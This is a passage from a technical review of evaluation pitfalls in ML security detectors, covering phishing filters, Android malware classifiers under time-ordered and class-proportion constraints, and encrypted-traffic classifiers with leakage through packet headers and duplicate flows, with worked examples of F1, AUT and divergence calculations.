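Adding the three suspect lists to the other 11 raised the AUC on a random split from 0.74 to 0.82. On the four unseen collections where AUC can be calculated, the average was 0.71 with or without them. The three lists did help on CEAS_08, so they carried some useful information.

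Nazario contains only phishing, so the 29% there is the model's sensitivity, meaning it missed about seven in ten phishing emails. Hamid and colleagues conclude that the ranking carries over to new collections but the threshold does not, much as with the tracking images. However, even the ranking performs only modestly. They also trained a classifier on the full text of the emails. It was 98.5% accurate on a random split, but they did not test it on withheld collections, so it is unknown how much of that accuracy depends on familiar archives.

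Language models may transfer to new mail collections better than older methods do. *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (2025) trained small language models and older methods on SpamAssassin or CEAS_08, then tested them on other collections. The older methods scored close to 1 on the test part of CEAS_08, but the language models did better on the unseen collections. However, these archives have been public for years, so the language models' general training may have included the test emails.

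A detector can also do worse on one collection than on another because that collection is harder. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the language model Llama 3.1 8B, before any training on phishing, was 78% accurate on SpamAssassin, 57% on a set of modern phishing and 49% on Enron. A trained detector that does worse on Enron than on SpamAssassin has therefore not necessarily failed to transfer. Comparing it with a detector trained on Enron would distinguish poor transfer from a harder collection.

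Labels such as "cross-dataset" need checking as well. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses the term for a test on CEAS_08, but divides that collection into training, tuning and test parts. If the detector is trained on the first part, the test shows that the method works when retrained on a second collection, but not that a detector trained on one collection works on another. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) uses a stricter design, training on the same six collections as Hamid and colleagues and keeping two others for testing only. One of these two has just 112 legitimate emails, so a single false alarm changes the detector's specificity by almost a percentage point.

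Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, tested phishing detectors that examine web addresses instead of message text. A random forest detected 86.3% of phishing addresses in cross-validation on 2016 data. When trained on that data and tested on later years, it detected 56.2% in 2019, 65.9% in 2021 and 56.9% in 2024. False alarms rose from 10.8% of harmless addresses to between 19% and 33%.

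Age alone does not explain these figures, since the detector did better on 2021 data than on 2019 data. The data came from four repositories, so a change of year may also have been a change of source. Fernando and Komninos largely avoided this problem in another experiment by training on the early part of a dataset and testing on the late part. On three datasets covering one to three years each, the random forest detected between 94% and 97% of phishing. The shorter periods and different features may account for some of the difference between the two experiments, but the later result suggests that the change of repository caused much of the drop in detection in the first.

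### A separate model for each sender

All these detectors are meant for mail from any sender. Dube (2025), in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, proposes training a separate model for each employee of a company to check whether that employee wrote a given message. The aim is to catch attackers who have taken over an account. Their mail comes from a genuine address and may contain no suspicious links.

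Dube tested the idea on two Enron employees, using 369 genuine emails from each and 1,017 false ones. The false emails came from other Enron staff, a collection of business fraud, and a language model that had rewritten one employee's emails in the style of the *New York Times*. On a random fifth of the data, a small neural network caught all 205 false emails for both employees, but it wrongly rejected 3 of 73 genuine emails for one and 4 of 73 for the other. At the lower rate, someone who sends 40 emails a day would have one or two of them flagged.

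An ordinary out-of-universe test is impossible for this system because an unseen sender has no model. An employee who writes ten emails a day needs more than seven working weeks to produce 369. For new staff, the useful facts are how many emails a model needs and what protects the account until then. The text-message spam detector proposed by Zeynalov and Mammadli has a milder form of this problem. It uses a sender's earlier messages, but it judges a sender's first message only by its content and time.

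However, a real attacker's emails would not be in the training data, and Dube's split does not test this case. The same 11 colleagues supplied false emails for both training and testing. Using some colleagues' emails only for testing would cover this case with little extra work. Testing on the employees' later emails would show whether their style stays stable.

Authorship verification estimates whether the same person wrote two texts, so it doesn't need a separate model for each person, and a single earlier email could be enough to start. In *Cross-domain authorship verification with feature interaction networks*, van Leeuwen, Bhulai and van der Mei (2026) explain that the task is harder because the system has to work for authors absent from its training data. Their method scored 0.654 overall on texts of different kinds, such as an email and a text message, up from 0.600 in a 2022 competition.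 Comparing two emails may be easier, but a company would still want better results before blocking mail on this basis.

### What frequent retraining requires

Developers can object that tests of frozen models are too pessimistic. Nobody in 2024 would still rely on a phishing detector last trained in 2016, and a filter that updates every day may face only one day of drift. The evidence partly supports them. Fernando and Komninos's random forest detected 68.9% of the 2024 phishing addresses when trained on 2021 data, against 56.9% when trained on 2016 data. *DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors of the domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. Those trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years, which is a good reason to retrain more often than that.

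Retraining helps only once the labels arrive. If a phishing campaign lasts three hours and the first confirmed reports take a day, the filter classifies the whole campaign with its old model. An attack on a single accountant may never be repeated, so even a perfect label would come too late to help. For such attacks, a test that keeps the model frozen gives a roughly accurate picture of the filter's performance, provided the tested model is no older than the one in use.

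The labels also have to be correct. Sculley and Wachman traced a sudden rise in their filters' errors to one message, a German stock tip in capital letters that the TREC data labelled as ham. The filters recovered, but they were receiving correct labels for nearly everything else. In ordinary use, wrong labels can be far more common. Suppose 1,000 phishing messages get past a filter and recipients report 5% of them. If the filter treats unreported mail as legitimate, it trains on 50 correct labels and 950 wrong ones. Attackers can make this worse by filing false reports. Dube recommends verifying user reports before retraining on them, which makes the labels more reliable but delays them.

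A new version can also be worse in some respects. Zeynalov and Mammadli list two versions of a text-message filter trained four days apart. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.0%, but sensitivity fell from 93.6% to 91.6%. If the validation messages changed between versions, some of the gain in accuracy may be due to easier messages.

Developers who rely on retraining can test it by replaying their own mail with user reports arriving when they actually did, without correcting wrong reports or adding missing ones. Investigators would need to label a random sample of the mail separately, because scoring the filter against user reports would count unreported phishing as legitimate. The developers should also state the error rate on mail that arrived before the first report of each campaign, since retraining on reports cannot improve it.

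## Android malware: rules for time order and class proportions

An Android app comes as a package that contains its code and a list of the permissions it needs. Many malware detectors classify the package without running it, using features such as those permissions, the system functions the code calls and any web addresses it contains. By 2018, researchers had published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for such detectors. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that faulty tests had inflated these scores and proposed rules for better tests.

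F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of malicious apps the detector flags, FP is the number of harmless apps it flags, and FN is the number of malicious apps it misses. The formula does not include harmless apps that the detector does not flag.

Pendlebury and colleagues blame two kinds of bias for inflated test results. Temporal bias comes from training on apps newer than the test apps, or from taking the malware and the harmless apps from different periods. Spatial bias comes from an unrealistic share of malware in the data.

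### Three constraints, and tests that break them

**Training before testing.** Every training app must be older than every test app. Ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part in turn, breaks this rule. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, which are comparable to senders. Under a random split, nearly every family in the test set also has members in the training set.

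In each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. If all the malware dates from 2012 and 2013 and all the harmless apps from 2015 and 2016, a detector can score well by labeling as harmless any app that calls a function added to Android in 2014. Training on older apps and testing on newer ones does not prevent this if each class keeps its own range of dates. Pendlebury and colleagues found this fault in the original evaluation of MaMaDroid, a detector based on which functions call each other. Phishing studies that combine old Enron mail with recent phishing have the same problem.

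Pendlebury and colleagues require the test set to contain a realistic share of malware. Estimates of that share among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers settled on 10%. MaMaDroid's best published score came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. The constraint applies only to the test set, so developers may train on whatever share works best.

### Published detectors under the new rules

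Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 12,735 were malware, from the public archive AndroZoo. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. Apps with no detections counted as harmless and those with at least four as malware. They left out apps with one to three detections, about 13% of the archive, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

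The table gives F1 for MaMaDroid and for Drebin, a linear classifier that uses permissions, function calls and similar features. Malware made up 10% of both the training and the test data. In the last row, the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
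| Malware and harmless apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three constraints met | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When 90% of the apps in both training and test data were malware, MaMaDroid's F1 was only slightly lower on later apps (0.96) than under cross-validation (0.97). But an F1 of 0.96 is little evidence of skill on such a test, because a program that called every app malware would score 0.947, with a precision of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 1.

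Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 in the extended edition of *TESSERACT*. This time, mismatched dates lowered Drebin's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30 instead of raising it. A clue about an app's age helps a classifier only if it is associated with the same class in the test as in training. Mismatched dates therefore make a test unreliable, but not always too easy.

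The ranking of detectors also depended on which years were used for training and testing. In the original study, a deep neural network using Drebin's features, later called DeepDrebin, held up better than Drebin over two years. Kan and colleagues found that this advantage had disappeared after four years. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained both detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the following year. Drebin did better when trained on data from 2014 or 2016, and DeepDrebin did better when trained on data from 2015 or 2017.

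### How the malware share changes precision

Drebin's errors in the original study can be used to calculate the effect of changing only the share of malware. Over the two test years, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and flagged 965 harmless ones. The test contained about 72,000 apps, roughly 7,200 malicious and 64,800 harmless, so Drebin caught 46.5% of the malware and flagged 1.5% of the harmless apps. The results below keep those two rates and the 7,200 malicious apps fixed while changing the number of harmless apps.

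| Malware share | Harmless apps | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 136,800 | 2,037 | 62% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 64,800 | 965 | 78% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 7,200 | 107 | 97% | 0.63 |
| 90% | 800 | 12 | 99.6% | 0.63 |

Every row uses the same detector, which misses the same malware. Pendlebury and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.62 at 90% malware, close to the calculated value. F1 rises only a little here because missed malware accounts for most of Drebin's errors. An unrealistic test raises F1 much more for a detector that flags more apps. For example, when Drebin was trained on data with 90% malware, its F1 on later apps rose from 0.45 with 10% malware in the test to 0.94 with 90%.

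Changing the share of malware in the training data can help. Pendlebury and colleagues chose the share using the last four months of the training year. For MaMaDroid, they raised it to 50%, which cut missed malware from 5,689 apps to 2,689 but raised false alarms from 274 to 4,160. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate.

### Area under time

To show how performance changes, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate F1 for each month of the test and summarise the monthly values as the area under time (AUT). For N months with scores f₁ to f_N,

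AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Suppose a detector's F1 in five successive months is 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, which add up to 2.50, so AUT is 2.50 / 4 = 0.625. This is slightly lower than the ordinary mean of 0.64 because the first and last months count half as much as the others.

AUT does not measure decline. If the same five scores came in reverse order, the detector would be improving, but its AUT would still be 0.625. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) also calculates a slope, the median change in F1 per month over all pairs of months. The slope is −0.10 for the invented series and +0.10 for the reversed series.

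Kan and colleagues deal with the same limitation by calculating AUT for shorter periods. Drebin's AUT over all four years was 0.50, compared with a cross-validated F1 of 0.85. Year by year, it was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so most of the decline came in the first three years. Kan and colleagues also tested a Windows malware detector trained on three months of data, which had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. A detector for malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks, which may be too short for much drift to appear.

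### The labour needed to slow the decline

All the figures so far come from detectors that are never retrained. Pendlebury and colleagues also tested three remedies. The first, which takes the most work, is to label every new app and retrain each month. The second, active learning, takes less work because it requires labels only for the apps the detector is least certain about. The third is rejection, in which the detector leaves uncertain apps unclassified and quarantines them until an analyst examines them.

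The table converts the number of apps into working days at a rate of 80 apps a day. Pendlebury and colleagues cite this earlier estimate of how many apps an average company can label by hand. Where the two detectors' figures differ, Drebin's comes first.

| Remedy over two years | Apps to examine | Working days | AUT, Drebin | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
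| Label 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Reject uncertain apps | 10,283 / 3,595 | 129 / 45 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Nine days of labelling improved Drebin almost as much as quarantining more than 10,000 apps. Labelling more than a quarter of the apps brought almost no further improvement. Over the four years of the extended study, labelling 1% of the apps (1,993) raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.63, while a newer rejection method raised it only to 0.54 and quarantined 29,391 apps.

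Using VirusTotal instead of analysts would save most of this labour, but its verdicts take about a year to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly so that the labels would have settled. Their retraining experiments therefore used more reliable labels than a company would have each month, and probably overstate the benefit of retraining.

MaMaDroid's AUT fell when it rejected uncertain apps. Although uncertain verdicts should be wrong more often than confident ones, rejecting them also removes correct detections, which can lower F1. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious apps and flags 20 harmless ones, so F1 is 120 / 180 = 0.67. It then rejects 30 apps: 20 malicious ones it had caught, 5 it had missed and 5 false alarms. A third of the rejected verdicts were wrong, yet F1 on the remaining apps falls to 80 / 130 = 0.62.

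Herzog and colleagues tested ten detectors on Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, and set each month's rejection threshold so that about 400 apps would go to analysts. For most detectors, F1 was lower on the accepted apps than on all apps. The exceptions included all four versions of Transcendent, a method that rejects an app if it looks unusual for the class the detector assigned it. A company that wants to use rejection should therefore test it on its own detector first and account for the analysts' time.

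### Two datasets that follow the rules and disagree

Chow and colleagues compared Transcendent and APIGraph, two well-known collections that both meet the three constraints. Transcendent contains the same 259,230 apps as the extended edition of *TESSERACT*. All five detectors they tested on both collections for the years 2014 to 2018 did better on APIGraph. Drebin's average AUT was 0.86 on APIGraph and 0.70 on Transcendent.

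The apps' sources are part of the explanation. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps came from Google Play, while 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive. To measure the effect of such a mixture, Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other sources. F1 was 0.90 on a test with the same arrangement. It fell to 0.08 when the test malware came from Google Play and the harmless apps from elsewhere, because Drebin had mostly learned to recognise the source.

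Even without this fault, detectors transferred poorly between markets. Drebin scored 0.78 when both training and test apps came from Google Play, but 0.27 when it was trained on Google Play apps and tested on apps from other sources. These tests mixed the dates, so unseen sources caused the drop, not time. Chow and colleagues recommend taking both classes from the same market and reporting each market separately.

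Chow and colleagues also disagree with Pendlebury and colleagues about how to date an app. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date on which the app's code file was last modified. They checked 25,000 apps and found that this date always matched the date on which VirusTotal first saw the file. Chow and colleagues accept that the two dates usually agree, but argue that neither shows when an app reached users. They recommend the date of publication in the app market. Where that is missing, they suggest the date on which AndroZoo collected the app, which for Google Play is typically five days after publication.

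The choice between file date and collection date changes the results. Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on Transcendent's 2016 apps and tested them on the apps from 2017 and 2018. Performance was stable when they sorted the apps by file date, but all five detectors declined more during 2017 and early 2018 when they sorted the same apps by collection date. File dates also make a dataset depend on when someone downloads it, because AndroZoo keeps adding apps with old file dates. A sample drawn in 2025 under Transcendent's rules had a noticeably different mix of families from the original.

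Collection dates also have gaps. AndroZoo added none of Transcendent's apps in 2015, so collection dates cannot put apps from the early years in order. The best date also depends on the use. A market that checks new apps first receives an app when its developer uploads it, whereas a service like VirusTotal first receives it when someone submits the file. Windows malware can have false dates too. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, discarded about 10% of their files because the date in the file was inconsistent with VirusTotal's. They acknowledge that this may have made the task slightly easier.

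### LAMDA: apps from 2013 to 2025

Most of these results concern apps from before 2019. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *LAMDA*, that covers a much longer period, with 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo dated 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year. The table shows the average results for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting.

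| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector stopped detecting most malware, but it did not flag new harmless apps more often. A company that monitored only complaints about false alarms would therefore have missed the problem.

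Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps to include more kinds of malware, although about 37% of the final collection is malware. This departs from the third constraint. With the error rates in the table and 10% malware, F1 would be about 0.88 for the held-out months and about 0.49 for 2018 to 2025, a somewhat smaller decline than the published one but still very large. The feature list also drew on apps from all years, which a developer in 2014 could not have done. The effect on the scores is unknown.

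F1 was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, then fell sharply between 2023 and 2024. The share of malware also varied from year to year, so sensitivity for each year would be a better guide than F1 to how quickly the detector aged.

### New families or changes in old ones

If detectors fail mainly on new malware families, developers need early examples of each one, plus fresh examples of known families if those change. According to Kalný and colleagues, a 2023 study of the Transcendent apps attributed detectors' decline mostly to particular malware families and hardly at all to harmless apps. Chow and colleagues describe the arrival of new families as the main cause. The share of families already known in 2014 fell steadily each year in Transcendent but showed no clear trend in APIGraph, where detectors did better. This difference fits Chow and colleagues' explanation, although APIGraph's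 separate sources could also account for the higher scores.

*AndroTruth* (2025) provides evidence that new malware families are not the only reason classifiers do worse on later apps. In its tests, classifiers had to identify each app's family, and the same families appeared before and after the cut date. Performance was still much worse than under a random split. Some of the gap may come from small training sets, since one method's macro-F1 rose from 0.43 with a cut at 2020 to 0.62 with a cut at 2022, which left more data for training.

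Families also differ in how much their features change. Only ten of LAMDA's 1,380 families appear in every year up to 2024. Haque and colleagues found that most of the ten kept similar features, while three (umpay, fakeapp and dnotua) changed sharply, especially around 2017 and 2018. Families that last a decade may be unusually stable, so these ten are weak evidence about the rest. A 2012 study, which Kalný and colleagues also discuss, found no significant drift within families, but it covered only a few.

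Researchers could separate the causes directly by dividing the later malware into families that were in training and families that were not, and reporting sensitivity for each group. The known families would give an out-of-time result and the new ones an out-of-universe-and-time result. Suppose overall sensitivity starts at 95%, and the later malware is split evenly between known families, with 80% sensitivity, and new ones, with 20%. Overall sensitivity falls to 50%, and new families account for most of the loss. Missing labels make this analysis difficult, since more than 150,000 of LAMDA's samples, equivalent to about 40% of its malware, have no family name.

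### Whether newer detectors hold up

Several recent detectors aim to resist drift. *TIF* (2025), for example, trains a detector to rely on features that stay stable over time. Herzog and colleagues tested it and nine other detectors on Hypercube. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and then gave it up to 400 new labels a month, about five days' work at 80 apps a day. F1 declined from July 2022 to December 2024 for every detector, at every labelling budget and in all five repetitions.

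Herzog and colleagues also tested some of the detectors on older collections. The decline was mild on Transcendent and absent on APIGraph and another set of AndroZoo apps. A developer who had tested only on APIGraph would have concluded that monthly labelling had solved the problem. Hypercube is the more convincing test because Chow and colleagues designed it to use publication dates and take both classes from the same market.

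Two studies from 2026 report much better results with teams of AI agents that do not train on a labelled set of older apps. In *Moirae* (2026), the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. The agents in *MARD* (2026) kept an F1 above 0.84 for five years. In the same study, CL-Malware's accuracy in 2021 was 71.4%, about ten points higher than in *Moirae*, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

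Accuracy is also a poor measure for this purpose. In 2021, *Moirae*'s system was 90.7% accurate but caught only about 77% of the malware. If 10% of the apps had been malicious, those figures would mean that it flagged about 8% of the harmless apps and that only about half of its alarms were correct.

More importantly, these may not be out-of-time tests. The training data of the agents' underlying models may have included public reports about the malware of 2017 to 2021, a problem similar to that of testing language models on old phishing archives. The older detectors in the comparison had no such information. Testing whether the agents can recognise new malware would require apps that first appeared after the underlying models' training data ended, with malware and benign apps drawn from the same market in realistic proportions.

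## Encrypted network traffic: pretrained models and simple baselines under honest splits

Unlike an Android malware detector, which can inspect an app's code, a traffic classifier has to identify the service behind a connection, such as a website, a video call or a game, without reading the connection's contents. Network operators want this information to, for example, give calls priority over downloads. Data crosses the internet in packets, and a flow is the series of packets that two computers exchange over one connection. Encryption hides the contents but not each packet's size, direction and timing, or its headers, which contain addresses and the numbers that keep packets in order. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in a survey of traffic classifiers, also titled *SoK*, that under TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic, the encrypted text reveals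 only its length.

Many recent classifiers process the raw bytes anyway, using a method borrowed from language models. Developers first pretrain a large neural network, the encoder, on unlabelled traffic by hiding some bytes and training it to fill them in. They then add a small classification layer and train on labelled traffic. Published accuracies for such models reach 98%.

### Numbers that give away the connection

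Some of these models classify single packets, and their developers usually split the packets at random. A flow can contain hundreds of packets, so most flows have packets in both the training and test sets. TCP, the protocol behind much web traffic, numbers the data in each direction from a random starting point. Packets from the same flow therefore have sequence and acknowledgement numbers close to each other and far from those of nearly every other flow. A classifier can use these numbers to match a test packet to its flow in the training data and copy the label. It can also match packets using header timestamps or IP addresses.

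Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, measured the effect on ET-BERT, a pretrained model that ignores IP addresses. The task was to match each packet to one of 120 websites.

| Test of ET-BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| Same split, without pretraining | 97.1% |
| Same split, sequence numbers and timestamps randomised in training and test | 52.2% |
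| Same split, the same fields randomised in the test only | 19.5% |
| All packets of a flow on the same side | 28.0% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of the split because its training set was also smaller, with every class cut to the size of the rarest. The third row is cleaner evidence because removing a few header fields lowered the score by 45 points while the packets on each side of the split stayed the same. In the second row, a model with random starting weights did almost as well as the pretrained one, so a random split cannot show whether pretraining helps.

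Zhao and colleagues also trained standard tree-based classifiers on hand-picked header fields. On the random split, a random forest without IP addresses was 92.6% accurate, not far behind ET-BERT. On the split that kept flows together, they compared the methods by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes. If three services have F1 scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, macro-F1 is 0.75, even if the third accounts for only 1% of the traffic. Without addresses, three tree-based methods scored between 0.39 and 0.41, ET-BERT scored 0.22, and four other pretrained models scored between 0.31 and 0.39.

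The tree-based methods reached between 0.78 and 0.82 when they were given addresses. Whether using addresses counts as cheating depends on how the classifier will be used. A website's address is a legitimate clue while the site stays on the same servers, but it is useless once the site moves, and keeping flows together in the split does not test for such a move.

Pretrained models did better when they were given several packets. In a test on whole flows, again with each flow entirely in either the training or the test set, netFound was 90.8% accurate on the 120 websites and the other four models were between 55% and 78% accurate. The test did not include the tree-based methods, so it does not show whether pretraining was responsible for these results.

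### Many flows from one recording

Keeping each flow on one side of the train-test split is not enough when one recording produces many similar flows. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* gives an example with 75 recordings from a 5G network, each containing a single app. The task was to sort flows into six types of service. A neural model's macro-F1 was 0.992 on a random split and 0.567 when all flows from a recording were kept in either the training set or the test set. AppScanner, a 2016 random forest that uses summary statistics of packet sizes, fell from 0.996 to 0.640. A decision tree given only the recording's identifier scored 0.983 on the random split.

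Some apps had only one or two recordings, so keeping each recording whole also removed entire apps from training. In one split, the game Roblox appeared only in the test set, and the only training examples of its category came from another app, Zepeto. The lower scores reflect both unseen recordings and unseen apps.

The decision tree can also help choose a split, and it takes little compute. The study recommends training a tree on one identifier at a time (recording, server address, port and so on) and using a split on which every tree fails. On the study's other collection, where only unseen servers lowered the score, this test would have shown the need to split by server address before anyone trained a large model.

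### A lookup of the most similar flow

Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, asked how well a classifier could do with almost no learning. Their baseline compares a new flow with every training flow and copies the label of the nearest one. The distance between two flows is

d = Σ (|sᵢ − s′ᵢ| + α|rᵢ − r′ᵢ| + β|tᵢ − t′ᵢ|)

where sᵢ is the size of packet i, rᵢ its direction (+1 or −1) and tᵢ the time since the previous packet. The sum covers at most the first 30 packets. Jerabek and colleagues chose the weights α and β and the number of packets on separate tuning data where it was available.

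Across 15 tasks from 12 datasets, the lookup averaged 2.88 points below the best published method but beat it on two datasets. Exact copies explain much of this success. In about half of the datasets, more than half of the flows had the same packet sequence as another flow, partly because apps and automatic updates send the same requests repeatedly. The lookup tended to do better on datasets with more copies of the same class (rank correlation 0.74).

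Identical flows with different labels also limit any classifier's accuracy. If 90 of 100 flows have no conflicting copy and the other 10 are identical, six from one app and four from another, the best possible accuracy is 96%. On CIC-DoHBrw, which is used to detect encrypted lookups of website names, the limit was 98.79% and the simple baseline reached 98.66%, so a better method using the same features could gain at most 0.13 percentage points. The limit does not apply to methods that use more features, one of which had a published accuracy of 99.81%.

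Jerabek and colleagues then split CIC-DoHBrw by IP address, so that the servers in the test set were absent from training. The baseline's accuracy fell from 98.66% to 79.61%, while the ceiling barely changed, to 98.59%. On this split, a better method could therefore beat the baseline by up to about 19 points. They did not test more complex methods on it, so it is unknown how much of that gap such methods would close.

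### One week of training and three weeks of testing

Jerabek and colleagues also tested the lookup on CESNET-QUIC22, four weeks of traffic from a Czech research network. They trained on week 44 and tested on each of the next three weeks.

| Test | Accuracy | Difference from random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 79.41% | – |
| Week 45 | 75.53% | −3.88 points |
| Week 46 | 71.88% | −7.53 points |
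| Week 47 | 70.99% | −8.42 points |

They conclude that random splitting raised accuracy by at least 3.5%. The smallest gap in their figures is 3.88 percentage points, and that gap more than doubled within two weeks.

Much of the decline may have come from Google changing the security certificates of most of its services in week 45. This would also help explain why *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* found no effect of time in the same collection, since its training data covered roughly the first 70% of the period and so included traffic from after the change. It also sorted flows into 18 broad categories, whereas the lookup had to tell 102 services apart. An out-of-time result can depend heavily on whether the cut date falls before or after one technical change.

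### Three pretrained models on later traffic

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, tested the pretrained models ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba on about eleven months of web traffic from 89 apps and websites, which they grouped into five types of service. In one test, they split the flows at random. In the other, they trained on flows from before 6 May 2021 and tested on flows from that date onward. The table gives macro-F1 for these three models and for their own model, SEROA.

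| Model | Random split | Later traffic | Random split, encoder frozen | Later traffic, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 0.939 | 0.746 | 0.551 | 0.500 |
| YaTC | 0.895 | 0.749 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| NetMamba | 0.904 | 0.745 | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| SEROA | 0.944 | 0.822 | 0.905 | 0.730 |

Liu and colleagues write that all three existing models scored above 0.90 on the random split, though YaTC's score was just below that. All three scored about 0.75 on later traffic.

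To check that the traffic itself had changed, they compared the distribution of each feature in the training and test data, separately for each type of service. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the feature's distributions in training and test, and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P ln(P / M) measures how far P is from the average distribution M. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. If a header field has one value in 80% of training flows and another in the other 20%, and each value appears in half of the test flows, the divergence is 0.05.

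Even a random split gives a small divergence by chance, so Liu and colleagues used one as the comparison. The average divergence was higher under the time-based split for all five types of service. This confirms that the features changed, but not that the change caused the whole drop in macro-F1. The random split could also have put flows from the same website visit in both the training and test sets, which would raise its score even without drift.

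Freezing the encoder and training only the small classification layer tests whether pretraining produced features that separate the services. With frozen encoders, the three existing models' macro-F1 on later traffic fell to between 0.21 and 0.50. Their scores were almost as low on the random split, so drift is not the main reason. Most of their ability to distinguish the services came from training the whole network on labelled examples. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' test, where ET-BERT had nearly the same accuracy without pretraining.

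SEROA hides and predicts only the parts of a packet that tend to stay stable over time, such as its length. It also trains the encoder to ignore fields that vary between connections and to remove clues to the recording date. With a frozen encoder, it scored 0.730 on later traffic, so pretraining can help if it avoids random bytes. But Liu and colleagues compared it only with other pretrained models. Unless a lookup or a tree-based method is tested on the same later flows, nobody can tell whether a score of 0.822 justifies the extra complexity.

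### Methods that do best on their own data

In *One Task to Rule Them All*, Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retrained three published methods on each other's datasets. DFattack uses only packet directions to recognise websites visited through Tor, a network that hides who is visiting them. UWTransformer uses packet sizes, directions and timings to recognise services in ordinary traffic from the telecoms company Orange. Flowpic turns packet sizes and times into a picture.

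DFattack was 98% accurate on its own Tor data, compared with 81% for UWTransformer. On the Orange data, DFattack was 71% accurate and UWTransformer 86%. Flowpic was 92% accurate on short extracts from its own dataset, compared with 76% for UWTransformer, but Flowpic came last on the other two datasets.

Recording length is part of the explanation. DFattack needs about 200 packets to do well, and its accuracy on its own data fell to 64% with only 50. Three-quarters of the Orange flows are shorter than that. Its high score was valid for long Tor recordings but was weak evidence of how well it would classify short flows.

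Akbari and colleagues then moved trained models between networks without retraining them. They matched 25 services across Czech and Orange traffic and gave every model the same features. The Czech test data came from the same network as the training data, about a week later.

| Model trained on Czech traffic, October 2021 | Czech test | Orange, June 2021 | Orange, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
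| UWTransformer | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Lookup of the nearest flow | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

These figures are accuracies. The October traffic from Orange was collected in the same month as the training data, so the change of network mattered far more than the passage of time. Some of the drop may come from different class shares, since the Czech data had equal numbers of flows per service and the Orange data did not. Training on Orange traffic and testing on Czech traffic gave similarly poor results.

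### Why equal scores do not mean equal methods

When many test flows have copies in training, a random split hides differences between methods. Suppose both methods classify every copied flow correctly, and copied flows make up a share c of the test. Then

gap in the test = (1 − c) × gap on flows without copies

If 90% of the test flows are copies of training flows, a complex model and a simple lookup can both classify those correctly. If the model also gets 80% of the other flows right and the lookup gets 50%, they score 98% and 95% overall, so a 30-point advantage on unfamiliar traffic shrinks to three points. Similarly, SEROA led ET-BERT by 0.005 on the random split and by 0.076 on later traffic.

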